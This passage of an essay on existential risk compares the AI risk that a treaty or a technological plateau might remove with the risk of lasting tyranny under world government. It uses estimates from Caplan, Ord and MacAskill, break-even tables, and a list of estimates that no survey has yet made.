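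Now suppose a treaty leaves countries independent but adds four percentage points to the chance that a world government eventually forms. On Caplan's figures, this adds about $0.04 \times (0.25 - 0.001)$, or one percentage point, to the risk of tyranny. The treaty is then worth having unless tyranny is more than ten times as bad as an AI catastrophe.

The next table gives the break-even weight on tyranny for several estimates of the AI risk that coordination would remove. Coordination is worthwhile if the weight on tyranny is below the figure shown.

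| Added risk of tyranny | AI risk 0.4% | AI risk 3% | AI risk 5% | AI risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 points | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 point | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

For most of these combinations, any weight between 0.5 and 2 leads to the same decision. The exact weight affects the decision only in the middle row, when the AI risk is 3% or more.

The result for a world government can also reverse if the risk of tyranny is already high without one. If a few people using AI already had a 20% chance of imposing a lasting tyranny, a world government with a 25% risk would add only five percentage points, and the break-even weight would rise from 0.4 to 2. If the risk without a world government were 25% or more, creating one would be worthwhile at any weight.

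The two estimates also cover different periods, a century for Ord's 10% and a millennium for Caplan's 25%. If the risk of tyranny were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would be about 2.8% per century, and a world government needed for only one century would break even at a weight of 3.5. But Caplan's condition allows the world government to form late in the period. If it existed for only half of the thousand years, the risk would be about 5.6% for each century it existed, and the break-even weight would be 1.8. The original figure of 0.4 is right only if humanity would need the world government for the full period of Caplan's forecast.

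MacAskill's views on extinction, by contrast, weaken the case for the treaty. He thinks that if humans died out, another intelligent species or an alien civilisation might well take their place. If these replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less. A lasting tyranny would prevent any such replacement, so it could count four times as heavily relative to extinction. This would be enough to reject the one-point treaty if the AI risk were 3%. The argument is weaker for an AI takeover, because the AI would probably occupy the place that others might have filled.

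Whether a treaty is worth attempting also depends on how likely it is to hold. If AI risk is 10%, the treaty adds one point of tyranny risk, and the two risks are weighted equally, a treaty that holds lowers the total by nine points. At a 50% chance of holding, the attempt is worthwhile unless failure would raise the risk by more than nine points. At a 10% chance, a one-point rise after failure cancels the benefit. The range in the critic's pause forecast is therefore wide enough to reverse the decision, although the chance of a pause is only a rough guide to whether a particular treaty would hold.

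### A similar sketch for a plateau

Ord's figures for a century are about 10% from AI and 7% from everything else. Suppose that a century-long plateau would leave a 2% risk from existing AI, and that better AI would halve the other dangers. The total risk is then

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.93 \approx 8.9\%$$

with the plateau and

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.965 \approx 13.2\%$$

without it. The plateau is clearly safer. But if AI and the other dangers each carry a 3% risk, which is close to the Metaculus forecasts, the totals are 4.9% with the plateau and 4.5% without it. The remaining danger from existing AI is then enough to make the plateau slightly worse.

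On Ord's figures, with the remaining AI risk still at 2%, a plateau stops being the safer option after about 230 years. This assumes the plateau removes the danger of advanced AI for good. If the same 10% risk returns when progress resumes, the plateau has only postponed it, unless people have used the time to make AI safer. The assumption that AI would halve the other dangers is also invented, since none of these surveys asked about it.

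### The estimates nobody has made

None of these surveys asked experts how likely a lasting catastrophe would be if a defeater, such as an AI treaty, a plateau or a defensive build-out, succeeded. That estimate is the most important one missing, and the available figures are poor substitutes for it.

| Input | Closest published figure | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, $P_0$ | Ord's 10% for AI | Already allows for some response to the danger |
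| Chance of holding, $d$ | 10% to 50% for a long pause | One person's forecast, with no deadline |
| Remaining AI risk, $r$ | The Delphi experts' 9% for misaligned AI | Assumes ordinary measures and covers lesser catastrophes |
| New risk, $q$ | Caplan's 25% | Concerns world government, including one formed by conquest |

These surveys also included no questions about how much a failed treaty would increase the danger, or how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with an AI takeover.

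Aird's collection has the same gap. In May 2020 it contained only six estimates of existential risk conditional on another event, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of human-level AI, and none of the six assumed that a safeguard had succeeded. According to the collection, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who put numbers on dangers from asteroids to AI in 2015, thought that the risk from bad global governance could not be quantified.

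Caplan's numbers alone cannot fill this gap. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and doubted that AI was a greater danger to his readers than flying. An analyst who compares his 25% with Ord's 10% is therefore combining the judgements of two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Guesses about what will happen over thousands of years deserve little weight, whoever makes them. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but we may not know whether Caplan's forecast was right until about the year 4008. A 5% chance over a thousand years is about one in 19,500 a year, and a 25% chance is about one in 3,500. No one has the experience to tell these apart by intuition. Someone making the same forecast in 1008 would have had to allow for the printing press, the telegraph and the atomic bomb.

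The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that every such estimate relies partly on made-up numbers, which is one reason they vary so widely. Caplan's figures are more useful as a statement of what he thinks matters than as predictions. His risk estimate is 250 times higher if the world ends up with one country than if the number of countries does not fall. Someone who rejects both numbers can still accept his argument for keeping countries independent.

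*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* describes better ways of questioning experts, developed by conservation biologists, and better ways of forecasting, developed by intelligence analysts, but finds that few other fields use them. Researchers could use these methods to produce the missing estimates by giving the same experts two descriptions of the world in 2050, one with a working AI treaty and one without. They could ask how likely a lasting tyranny is in each, and how likely earlier signs of trouble are, such as inspectors gaining the power to search homes or a government refusing to let the treaty's limits expire. If a treaty came into force, researchers could check the forecasts of those early signs within a few years.
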